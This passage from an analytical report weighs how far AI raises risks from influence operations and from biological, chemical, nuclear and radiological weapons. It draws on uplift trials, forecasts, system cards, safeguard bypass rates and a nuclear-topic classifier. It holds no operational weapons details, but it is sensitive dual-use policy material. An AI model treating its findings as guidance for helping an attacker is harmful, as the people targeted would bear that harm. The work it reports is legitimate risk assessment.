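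No operation in OpenAI's 2026 reports worked in the way Schroeder and colleagues fear. That is only weak evidence against their argument, because they are describing future operations and a good one would be hard to spot. Their argument seems most plausible for small communities with few moderators. Personas seem less likely to dominate a national debate, where they would compete with broadcasters, politicians and each other.

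### Smaller languages and local elections

Good writers were always easier to find in English than in many other languages, so AI probably makes more difference where an operator used to struggle with the language. The campaign against Japan's prime minister began in October 2025 with a slightly unnatural Japanese hashtag, and a more idiomatic version appeared in November, so even a state with hundreds of staff had apparently got the wording wrong at first. The accounts OpenAI banned in June had asked for text in Italian, Japanese and the written Chinese used in Taiwan, as well as English.

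The Argentine campaign shows how this could help smaller groups. It defended one arrested man, and a group doing that would once have needed a team of fluent local writers. Most of the campaign's ChatGPT users wrote their instructions in Russian, some of them from Armenia or Uruguay, and ChatGPT wrote the text in Argentinian Spanish. A user in Pakistan had links to a business that runs such campaigns for hire. The campaign's social media posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but regional news outlets published some of its articles.

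Local elections were protected in a similar way, because few people would pay a skilled writer to study one town. If a chatbot texted all 2,000 voters in a council race, it would have 34 conversations at the reply rate from the midterms and change about seven minds at best. That is the same tiny proportion as in a national campaign, and it would matter only in a very close race. Seven votes used to cost far more to win than they were worth, but software could make the same attempt in hundreds of towns. Most attempts would achieve nothing, and few towns have the polls or reporters needed to detect the ones that worked.

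## Biological weapons: written knowledge, practised skill and organisation

A biological weapon is a physical object, so AI can mostly only advise the person at the laboratory bench, whereas software can produce nearly everything an influence operation makes. How much AI's advice helps depends on what has stopped people from making these weapons so far. Several scholars of past weapons programmes think it was a lack of practised skill and good organisation, which are hard to supply through advice. Others think written guidance can take people much further than those scholars believe. Recent laboratory trials have begun to test part of this disagreement.

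### What past programmes lacked

The Soviet Union ran the largest known biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Despite its money and specialists, the programme had great trouble moving work between sites. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2026) describes two weapons that scientists at a Russian institute designed for other facilities to produce. Those facilities received detailed written instructions and samples, but their staff could not make the weapons until members of the original team came to help. A plant in Kazakhstan took five years to produce one of the two weapons. The visitors supplied the missing knowledge, but adapting the process to the new site required three additional years of testing, and the result differed from the original design.

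The staff at these plants had state support and full documentation, so the delay is good evidence that the documents left something out. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks the missing knowledge includes several kinds. Individuals have know-how from years of practice, some of it unconscious. Teams have knowledge that no single member holds, and much of it disappears when the team splits up. Organisations have working habits that help people learn from each other or prevent it. Software that coaches one person would mainly help with individual know-how.

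Kathleen Vogel, who has interviewed former weapons scientists, has long argued that people and institutions matter more than access to new technology.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, is the usual example of a private group that tried to make biological weapons. In the early 1990s it had thousands of members, some with graduate training in science, and assets commonly estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars. Its biological programme ran for several years and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody. A small circle of followers did the work in secret for a leader they could hardly contradict, so they had few chances to learn from mistakes. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers this typical of covert programmes, whose members usually start with little relevant expertise and then, to avoid detection, organise their work in ways that hinder learning.

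Neither case isolates the effect of skill. Aum was short of several things, so its failure doesn't show whether better advice would have been enough. The Soviet plants were meant to produce weapons for an army, so the five years they took don't show how long a less ambitious project would take. But the two cases show that money and a few qualified people have not been enough.

### The argument that the barrier is overstated

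In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They examined what past technical projects had needed to succeed and concluded that a language model could put those elements into words. They then questioned three models from 2024 about work relevant to weapons and judged the guidance accurate. In their view, models could already guide a motivated person.

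On this account, much of what people call tacit knowledge is ordinary knowledge that nobody has written down in the right place. A chatbot can answer a beginner's next question, which a textbook cannot do. A result from the trial by Hong and colleagues supports this view. The researchers expected one task to be hard because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, but far more participants succeeded at it than they predicted, even without AI.

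The argument is weaker where it assumes that accurate guidance leads to finished work. Brent and McKelvey assessed what the models wrote but did not have a novice carry it out. They could also recognise a good answer, which a beginner often cannot. The Soviet plants also had accurate instructions, and the people reading them were better trained than a novice.

One of Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's two main objections to arguments of this kind is that they define tacit knowledge too narrowly, as a collection of tips that someone could write down. Users have to adapt even perfect instructions to the equipment, supplies and people at their own site, and they need enough background to notice when the advice is wrong.

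The second objection is that assessments concentrate on the earliest stage of development. Turning a biological agent into a weapon takes several more stages, each of which needs different skills and can ruin the work already done. The American and Soviet programmes both lost material at intermediate stages. Somebody also has to make the stages fit together, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley calls integration. Since the 1980s, people have predicted that one new technique after another would remove the need for expertise, and these "de-skilling" accounts mostly ignore this problem.

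Kremer's chain supports the second objection, because improving one stage achieves little if the others are still likely to fail. But the comparison with earlier false alarms is imperfect, because each earlier technique helped with a particular kind of laboratory work, whereas a general-purpose model can give advice on almost any subject. Whether that advice would be good enough is an empirical question, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends studying it by observing what scientists who use AI can do.

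### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest published attempt to observe this directly, although it used beginners instead of scientists. The nonprofit Active Site, which had Vogel on its advisory board, ran it in the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that used low-risk materials and stood in for work that somebody could misuse.

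The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, and they received safety training and the goal of each task, but no other instructions. They had to find their own methods and choose supplies from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the usual safety filters switched off. The scientists who checked the results did not know which participants had used AI.

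The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four participants with AI did (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur by chance about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

The partial results looked better for AI. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks and a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. In a statistical model, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI may have made no difference or even reduced success. They chose this pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered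 in advance.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it increasingly believed it would have helped. On the one task where the researchers could check, heavier users of AI did no better than lighter users.

### What so few successes can show

Hong and colleagues had planned for many more people to finish than did. When they set the sample size, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. That gap would have been easy to detect with about 75 people in each group.

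Because only five people in the internet group succeeded, at least 13 people in the AI group, or 17%, would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant under the test the researchers used. Ten successes with AI, twice as many as without it, would not have been enough. The researchers calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a true rise from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to about 17%.

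The trial is much more informative about large effects. On the main measure, the 95% confidence interval for AI's effect runs from 0.24 to 2.62 times the completion rate without it. Even at the top of that range, only about 17% of novices with AI would have finished, although somebody else had equipped the laboratory for them.

That was less than most experts expected. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results. Thirty of them were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

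| Source of the estimate | Completion without AI | Completion with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Assumption in the trial's design | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the work best but made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because experts forget how hard a task is for a beginner. There were only 17 of them, so this could also be chance. The forecasters had overestimated both what novices could do without AI and how much AI would add.

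The trial was easier than a real project in some ways and harder in others, so its results could mislead in either direction about real attempts. The organisers simplified some of the work and let participants treat the tasks separately. But participants could not ask anyone for help or study at home, and they had only eight weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that the most capable AI could do.

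### A smaller trial

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. Ten employees with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure, five with OpenAI's o1 model and five with only the internet. Three of the five with AI finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about a quarter of the time.

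After a second attempt, four of the five people with AI had succeeded. The paper reports three successes in the other group, although the attempts it describes include only two. An expert helped anyone who got stuck, so the final totals are weak evidence of what novices could do alone.

The pilot is more useful for what the researchers saw. An earlier version of the AI, which could talk and watch video, often told volunteers to press a red button on machines that had no red button. Volunteers who used the final version complained that reading its long answers slowed their work. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that small studies like theirs should focus on observing how AI helps or misleads people and not expect statistical significance.

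### Why the results are better on a screen

The computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, in which AI made novices far more accurate, used some of the same models as the laboratory trial. The age of the models therefore cannot explain why AI helped so much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work.

The computer trial had 57 participants. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy, and 47 had technical backgrounds and could program. They worked on eight sets of biology problems, spending up to 13 hours on the longest. Four sets had scores from experts working without AI, and Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI beat the experts on three. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question, so the comparison may overstate the novices' advantage.

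The models often scored higher alone than the novices did with the models' help. Some participants must have ignored good answers or failed to ask for them. People who use a model this ineffectively may also get bad results in a laboratory, however good their manual skill.

Hong and colleagues suggest a related reason for the gap, which is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant facts. A novice in a laboratory has to notice a problem and then describe it in ordinary words. The trial also required success at several tasks in a row, whereas each correct answer on a benchmark earns credit separately.

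Bad advice is another part of the explanation. Rodriguez and colleagues re-examined one task in which 12 of the 56 people in the AI group who seemed to have a fair chance had succeeded, or 21%. Once they excluded people whose earlier mistakes meant their attempts could not have worked, 29 remained, and the success rate rose to as much as 41%. The original figure had made the hands-on work look harder than it was. They also found that the 2025 models handled badly worded questions, the kind beginners ask, much worse than newer models did.

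It matters which explanation is right. Bad advice should become rarer as models improve, and newer models may need less skill from the user. Practised skill would improve much more slowly, because a person still has to acquire it. The evidence so far suggests that both contributed, but it doesn't show in what proportion.

### Novices or practitioners

Both laboratory trials studied novices, but people with scientific training may be a greater concern. Some members of Aum's biological programme had such training, and the FBI attributed the 2001 letter attacks in the United States to a government biodefence scientist. Practitioners can tell a good answer from a bad one and may need help with only one or two parts of a project. In Kremer's chain, people who already perform the other steps reliably gain the most from fixing a weak one.

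The available tests give this argument some support. In early 2024 OpenAI asked 50 biology experts and 50 students to answer questions about creating biological threats, with and without GPT-4. With GPT-4, the experts' accuracy was 0.88 points higher on a ten-point scale and the students' was 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. In trials that Anthropic reported in April 2026, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on written plans with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. Even the best plans had flaws that kept them from being fully workable. These tests measured only written work, and the gap between writing a plan and carrying it out in a laboratory may apply to practitioners too, if less strongly.

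The usual counterargument is that novices far outnumber trained biologists. Imagine a country with 100 million adults, of whom 100,000 are trained biologists, and suppose that one person in a million in either group would attempt mass murder. That gives about 100 novices and 0.1 biologists who would make an attempt. For the two groups to be equally dangerous, each of those biologists would have to be about 1,000 times as likely to succeed as each novice.

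A ratio of that size is possible. In the earlier example of Kremer's chain, a weak step succeeded 5% of the time and a strong one 90%, so a strong step was 18 times as likely to succeed. A practitioner with no weak steps would be about 5,800 times (18 × 18 × 18) as likely to succeed as a novice with three, and practitioners would pose most of the risk. If AI made two of the novice's weak steps reliable, the ratio would fall to 18, and novices would pose more than 50 times as much risk as practitioners. The greater danger could therefore shift from practitioners to novices even if the same people wanted to do harm.

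The numbers are invented, and willingness is probably not spread so evenly. But the example suggests that trials of novices could give a late warning. AI should make practitioners more capable before it can help a beginner complete a whole project, and a test that includes only beginners would miss the earlier change. Brent and McKelvey similarly argued, in an earlier version of their paper, that existing benchmarks don't measure help to people who are already skilled.

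No published laboratory trial appears to have measured what AI adds for practitioners. They are harder to recruit than students, and they differ more in ability, which makes two randomly chosen groups less alike. Researchers could reduce the effect of these differences by having each person do two similar tasks, one with AI and one without. One of the senior researchers on Active Site's trial calls for pilot studies of this kind to begin now, in an essay published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as some biology benchmarks, so the researcher considers a shortage of people who can run such studies a bigger obstacle than money.

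### Since the summer of 2025

Assessments of how much AI can help an attacker have changed quickly. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) concluded that the public models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with the internet alone. It cited an American government commission that had reached the same view in January 2024. By 2025, AISI was reporting that models could outperform people with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

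Anthropic judged in its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups that wanted to cause harm. Its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) applied two thresholds. Anthropic judged that this model had passed the first because it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not passed the second, which requires AI to replace the rare expert talent that Anthropic calls "the limiting factor in developing novel weapons".

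The first judgement and Active Site's result can both be right, because they are about different things. Anthropic was assessing a model released a year after the trial, and was considering users with basic technical training, who are closer to practitioners than most of the trial's participants were. The thresholds also describe what a model could do for somebody, so a model might cross the first one even if most people who used it still failed.

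Anthropic assessed its own model, and no one has published a trial in which people used it to do laboratory work of this kind. *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside critique of the September assessment, calls on the company to run more tests with human participants and to commission independent assessments. Other developers have published less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found in July 2025 that Anthropic was the only one of seven leading developers to have reported any trial with human participants. In November 2026, Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) described a small trial in which novices wrote plans with either Reflection's new model or a rival model. Reflection acknowledged that the trial did not test practical skill or access to materials, and said laboratory trials were at an early stage.

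There is better evidence that AI now helps working scientists at the bench. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* reported that GPT-5 had suggested changes that made a routine laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient, though the result covers only that procedure. Almost a year later, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tests based on raw experimental data. The company pointed out that earlier benchmarks used images chosen for publication, which may leave out the failed experiments and unclear pictures of ordinary laboratory work. Help with interpreting such raw data is much closer to what novices lacked in 2025.

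After learning Active Site's results, forecasters expected only 7% of novices using AI to finish if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low, because forecasters made them before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how much of the earlier models' bad advice newer models no longer give. But 7% could be about right if lack of practised skill was a larger obstacle than bad advice. Repeating the trial with late-2026 models would do more to settle this than another benchmark, since models already beat most experts on the existing ones.

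Developers also limit who can get this help. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* announced one model in two forms, a public version with strong biology safeguards and a less restricted version for approved organisations. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that 89.6% of their participants had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards then in place. Anthropic has since strengthened its safeguards, so that figure is a poor guide to current models.

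### Materials, screening and detection

Outside a trial, people also have to obtain materials. Access to controlled materials is the main limit on nuclear weapons. Romero-Severson and colleagues think biology is different because much of its equipment is in common use, which leaves skill as one of the main barriers. Some biological supplies are still subject to checks, and advice from AI does not change what a supplier is willing to sell.

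One such check is for suppliers of made-to-order genetic material to screen both the order and the customer. Signatories of a 2026 open letter, cited in *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), want governments to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. Where screening works, it limits skilled and unskilled people alike, so it could become more important if AI makes skill less scarce.

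Export controls can make both materials and expertise scarcer. According to Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, they force a covert programme to combine supplies from different sources, which may not be compatible, so its staff have to do extra research to make them work together. The resulting delay may look like a lack of skill even though the controls caused much of it.

Fear of discovery has similar effects. Iraq, the Soviet Union and the cult Aum Shinrikyo sometimes paused their programmes, moved equipment, or destroyed documents and stocks because they expected an inspection or police activity. So inspectors may slow a programme even if they do not find it. The Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans these weapons, has no system for checking that members comply, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley recommends adding one with on-site inspections.

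Outsiders cannot easily tell which of these limits matters most. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that governments and companies keep important evidence about malicious actors and the technical obstacles they face confidential to prevent misuse. Public research therefore relies heavily on past weapons programmes and harmless substitutes for the real work.

The forecasts give a rough idea of how much skill matters among all these limits. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. The median answer was 0.3% before they saw the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. When they imagined a future trial in which 25% of novices finished with AI and 5% without it, the median was 0.7%. A fivefold gain in laboratory success roughly doubled the initial estimate, perhaps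 because the forecasters expected materials, detection or a lack of willing attackers to stop most of the newly capable people.

But the question also covered accidents, such as a research laboratory leak, which depend much less on what novices can do. If accidents made up 0.2 percentage points of the original 0.3% and that risk stayed the same, the risk of a deliberate attack would have risen from 0.1% to 0.5%, also a fivefold increase. That would mean the forecasters were treating skill as the binding constraint after all.

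## Nuclear, radiological and chemical weapons: where controlled materials set the limit

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Producing it takes the kind of industrial plant that only states have built, and no non-state group is publicly known to have obtained enough for a weapon. Design knowledge is easier to obtain, as an American weapons laboratory found in the 1960s.

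### Three physicists and a library

In 1964 the Livermore laboratory in California asked two young physicists to design a nuclear weapon without secret information. The exercise was called the Nth Country Experiment, with "Nth" standing for the unknown next country to get the bomb. A third physicist joined later. According to declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2025), they could use published literature and the laboratory's computers. They communicated with their supervisors only in writing, so that no one's reactions could hint that they were on the right track. After about three years they had a design that the laboratory considered credible, and an experienced weapons designer told them it would have worked.

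So even in 1967, the explicit knowledge needed for a design was available to people who could understand it. The three had the advantage of knowing that a bomb was possible, which the scientists of the Second World War had not known. But James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the final report, suggested that not just any three physicists could have done it. The laboratory chose people who had shown they could do independent research, and these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. The exercise therefore provides little evidence about what novices could do.

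The test of the design was also hypothetical. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in *Reexamining the Nth Country Experiment* (2012), points out that designing a weapon on paper is far easier than producing the material and assembling a device without getting killed. According to the laboratory's own figures, the design took about three person-years, whereas the plant to produce the material would have employed several hundred people. If the plant employed 300, the design took about 1% of the labour needed to run it for a year.

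### Why Los Alamos needed thousands of people

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi made the best-known case that skill matters even here, in a 1995 article called "Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons". In a summary for The Independent, they describe how physicists on the wartime Manhattan Project first thought the hard part would be producing the material. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

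The "uninvention" in MacKenzie and Spinardi's title is the loss of weapons designers' tacit knowledge. They concluded that this knowledge could die out if every country stopped designing weapons for long enough, and a later generation would have to reinvent part of it.

Frank held a similar view, although the experiment he supervised might seem to contradict it. He rejected the popular idea that the bomb had a secret that could be passed to another country on a few sheets of paper. Stolen blueprints might convey some basic facts, but he thought most technical people would say that understanding is much harder to transfer.

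A new nuclear weapons programme would need fewer people than the thousands at Los Alamos, who had to work out almost everything for the first time, but more than the three physicists in the Livermore exercise, which stopped before anyone made anything. It would still need fissile material, however many people it had.

### What a state needs and what a group lacks

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, gives what it calls an incomplete list of what a country needs to build nuclear weapons: fissile material, processing plants, several kinds of specialist, money, sites, and institutions that can manage a very large construction project. A determined state can acquire most of these in time. It can send students abroad, let its engineers learn from failures, and pay for both over decades, so a lack of tacit knowledge mostly just delays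 it.

A state's shortage of material is partly a shortage of skill, because skilled people have to build and run the plants that produce it. Iran's opponents seem to have thought both mattered. In June 2025, Israel bombed Iranian nuclear facilities and killed a number of the country's nuclear scientists. But according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), American and Israeli efforts to destroy the facilities and force Iran to negotiate the programme away have not succeeded so far.

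A non-state group cannot build such a plant, and without material its skill makes no difference, as in the fixed-proportions model. In Kremer's chain, however, skill matters if the group has some chance of obtaining material. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this chance is 1 in 1,000 and that a group with material has a 1 in 10 chance of making a working weapon. Its overall chance is then 1 in 10,000. If AI supplied all the missing skill, the overall chance would rise tenfold, to its maximum of 1 in 1,000. Better protection of the material could cancel the whole increase.

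Nobody knows the second number, because no group is known to have reached that stage and so there is no record of how many would fail at it. Robert Selden, one of the Livermore physicists, later said that a terrorist group could do it if it were "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Very few groups fit that description, but it does mean that design skill is a less dependable barrier than the first.

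### Keeping the material scarce

Governments can keep a material scarce for decades but cannot do the same with knowledge. A large part of the reason is that stealing material leaves a shortfall inspectors can measure, whereas someone can copy a document without removing the original.

States that accept International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards declare their nuclear material, and the agency's inspectors check the records against their own measurements. Seals and cameras help them notice changes between visits. If the figures don't match or a state refuses access, the agency can report the matter to the UN Security Council. It did so with Iran in 2026, according to a news item listed alongside the Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026).

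Export controls require companies to get a licence before selling certain specialised plant equipment abroad, which lets their governments check who the buyer is and refuse the sale. A state that can't buy the equipment has to make its own, which takes more people and more time. The delay gives intelligence agencies longer to notice, and a large industrial site is difficult to hide from satellites.

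Existing material also needs guarding. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security*, a summary of workshops that the AI industry body held with nuclear security experts in 2025, describes two long-standing principles. They are to surround a target with several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure leaves it exposed, and to give the most dangerous material the strictest protection.

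These measures seem to have worked well so far. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, credit the system of treaties and controls with limiting nuclear weapons to nine states, though part of the reason must be that many other countries could have built them and chose not to. The materials also stay scarce only while governments keep enforcing the controls, much as banks stopped serving counterfeit software sellers only after sustained pressure.

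### Radioactive sources and chemical precursors

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It would generally do far less harm than a nuclear weapon, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has called the "dirty bomb" a weapon of mass disruption for that reason. A radiological weapon also requires much less expertise, so the obvious barrier is control of the material. Radioactive sources have many everyday uses and can't be confined to a few guarded sites, so governments license the owners and track the sources.

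NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026), a newsletter from the American agency responsible for nuclear security, says the mission of the agency's nonproliferation office is to "deny, detect, and defeat" nuclear and radiological threats. Denial comes first, which fits the view that access to material is the main barrier, but a mission statement doesn't establish that it is.

Control of materials is a less clear-cut limit on chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) enforces the treaty that bans them. Member states declare certain chemicals and precursors, the ingredients from which others are made, and OPCW inspectors check the declarations. Because many precursors have large legitimate markets, the treaty sorts the chemicals it lists into three groups, with the tightest rules for those with the fewest peaceful uses. These controls make precursors harder to misuse,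 but they can't make them as rare as fissile material.

Non-state groups have overcome both the material and the skill barriers to chemical weapons, but the two clearest examples had far more money and people than most such groups. International investigators attributed chemical attacks in Syria to Islamic State as well as to the government. Islamic State controlled territory at the time and so resembled a small state in some ways. The cult Aum Shinrikyo killed people with a chemical weapon after its biological programme had failed.

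Official bodies don't say with confidence whether expertise or access to materials is the greater barrier to chemical weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts wrote for governments, concludes that it "remains difficult to assess" how far material barriers still constrain people seeking biological or chemical weapons. A 2024 US Department of Homeland Security report linked the risk from AI to weaknesses in American regulation and enforcement, according to ExecutiveGov's *DHS Releases Report on Impact of AI on CBRN Threats*. On that view, expertise and control of materials both limit the harm, and AI adds more risk where the controls are weak.

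### What governments and developers conclude about AI

The most detailed official assessment for chemical weapons is OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which a working group of its scientific advisers published in March. The group found that people could misuse AI tools to reduce the expertise and time needed to design or modify toxic chemicals. It also expects automated laboratories, still mostly found in advanced research, to become less dependent on tacit knowledge. Slides from April, OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sum up the group's overall conclusions as "Significant opportunity, with managed risk".

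The finding about expertise mainly concerns design. States worked out how to make chemical weapons more than a century ago, so a faster way to design new ones would help an advanced programme more than a small group that lacks ingredients and practice. The working group's point about automated laboratories could matter more in the long run, because it concerns the practical work.

AI developers have been more worried. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment also treated the two kinds of weapon together, so it doesn't show how much of the concern is about chemical weapons.

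For nuclear weapons, public assessments put less weight on the information AI models can provide. The workshop summary concludes that the "principal bottleneck" for a malicious actor is access to material, and therefore suggests that testing and strengthening the security of facilities may be more useful than concentrating on the capabilities of AI models. The participants thought AI could speed up existing threats but was unlikely to create new ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a section on biological and chemical weapons but none on nuclear ones.

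This confidence rests on limited public evidence. Much of the relevant information is secret, so a company cannot easily test its own models, as Anthropic acknowledged in a statement quoted in Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). Anthropic worked with NNSA on a classifier, software that sorts worrying conversations about nuclear topics from harmless ones. It was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. If one nuclear conversation in 1,000 were worrying, and the classifier were equally accurate on both kinds, it would flag about 42 harmless conversations for each worrying one it caught. That is manageable if people review the results, but a flag alone would not be a safe basis for accusing someone. Anthropic reported in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* that it had put the classifier into use and that early results were good.

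Academic opinion on states is more cautious. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly*, cite research warning that AI may eventually help countries overcome the bottlenecks in building a bomb, but they also expect AI to improve monitoring. Allison and Herzog describe a race between technologies that help states develop weapons and technologies that help others detect them, and warn that detection alone may no longer be enough. A National Academies webinar announcement, *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, lists monitoring of nuclear materials among AI's possible uses. None of these sources measures whether AI helps weapons development more than detection.

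### Could AI weaken the controls themselves?

AI might matter even where material sets the limit, if it made the controls on that material less effective. The OPCW working group raised this concern about procurement, warning that as chemistry becomes more automated and remote, monitoring based on purchases of chemicals and equipment "may provide only a partial picture". It recommended more oversight of the digital services involved. The group did not report a case in which the problem it warned about had occurred.

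The clearest public warning about deception comes from industry. The experts at the Frontier Model Forum's workshops thought AI could in theory help someone mislead the staff of a nuclear facility, though they called their findings preliminary. Among official bodies, OPCW (2025) listed cyberattacks on chemical facilities as one of the new security risks from AI, a related but different concern.

Governments have not agreed on a response. Herzog and colleagues report that negotiators at the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty removed specific language on AI-related nuclear risks from the final draft. The conference then ended without consensus on any outcome document.

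## Willingness, trust and the risk of being caught

Few people try to get the materials for a weapon. Many chemists, doctors, soldiers and programmers learn things at work that could do great harm, but almost none use them to hurt anyone. Those who do want to cause harm often need accomplices, who may cheat them or talk to the police. More skill doesn't solve that problem, although software that did the accomplices' work might.

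### Skilled people who do no harm

START's *Temporal Sequencing, Incident Sophistication, and Terrorist Outcomes* (2016), a brief from a terrorism research consortium at the University of Maryland, analyses 504 terrorist plots in the United States between 1980 and 2015. That is about 14 a year, in a country with more than a million engineers and many millions of people with military training. Many of the plots were not attempts at mass murder. For example, 126 were by environmental extremists, who have mostly damaged property.

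The data come largely from federal court cases, so they leave out plots that nobody discovered. But even if they left out nine plots out of ten, there would have been only about one plot a year for every two million Americans.

Attempts may be rare partly because some people who want a terrible weapon expect to fail and never start. Some of what looks like unwillingness could therefore be a lack of skill. Trained people are a better test of willingness because a lack of skill is less likely to stop them, and they almost never attack either.

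The people who do attack are often bad at it. START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017) counts 121 plots between 1993 and 2017, of which 15 succeeded completely and another 10 had some success. According to the National Institute of Justice's *How Terrorists Learn*, the political scientist Michael Kenney found basic mistakes and "sheer sloppiness" in both the Madrid train bombings of 2004 and the London bombings of 2005. The two attacks still killed more than 240 people, so incompetence is a poor safeguard when the method is simple.

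Kenney distinguishes formal technical knowledge from practical know-how, much as other researchers on this subject distinguish explicit from tacit knowledge. Two of the London bombers had trained in Pakistan, but the National Institute of Justice's *Organizational Learning and Islamic Militancy* says this training merely added to what they knew from growing up in Britain. A chatbot could replace the training more easily than it could replace that local knowledge.

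### Why so many engineers?

People willing to cause harm are not a random sample of the population. In *Why are there so many Engineers among Islamic Radicals?*, Gambetta and Hertog (2009) listed 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. They found the degree subject of 178 members, and 78 of these (44%) had studied engineering, compared with about 18% of male students in the same countries. The missing degree subjects are unlikely to explain this difference. Even if none of the other 226 members was an engineer, engineers would make up 19% of the whole sample, while only about 3.5% of working men are engineers.

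Gambetta and Hertog found no evidence that Islamist extremist groups generally deliberately sought out willing people with technical skills, and personal trust seemed to matter more. The Carnegie Endowment's *Engineers of Jihad* (2009) describes recruitment for technical skills as the conventional explanation for why these groups include so many engineers. In Farrell's interview with them, *This new book explains why so many Islamist extremists have studied engineering*, they said that only 15% of the engineers whose role they could identify had made bombs. Engineers were no more likely than other graduates to have technical roles.

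A second possibility is that a few early members happened to be engineers and recruited their friends. This could explain one group, but the same pattern appears in groups that grew up separately in North Africa, South-East Asia and the Palestinian territories.

Gambetta and Hertog prefer to combine two other explanations. One is that engineering attracts people who like order and clear answers, which might also draw them to certain ideologies. In a 1984 survey of male American academics, 46% of engineers were both religious and conservative, compared with 11% of social scientists. Outside the Muslim world, engineers also turn up in far-right groups but almost never in left-wing ones. The survey is rather indirect evidence, since American professors may have little in common with Egyptian militants.

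The other explanation is frustrated ambition. Engineering degrees in many Muslim countries attract the most ambitious students, who may become bitter when the economy has no suitable jobs for them. Saudi Arabia, where engineers have had good prospects, is the exception. Only 2 of the 20 Saudi militants whose subject was known had studied engineering. The sample is small, but it is consistent with this explanation and with Becker's view that good legal work keeps people out of crime.

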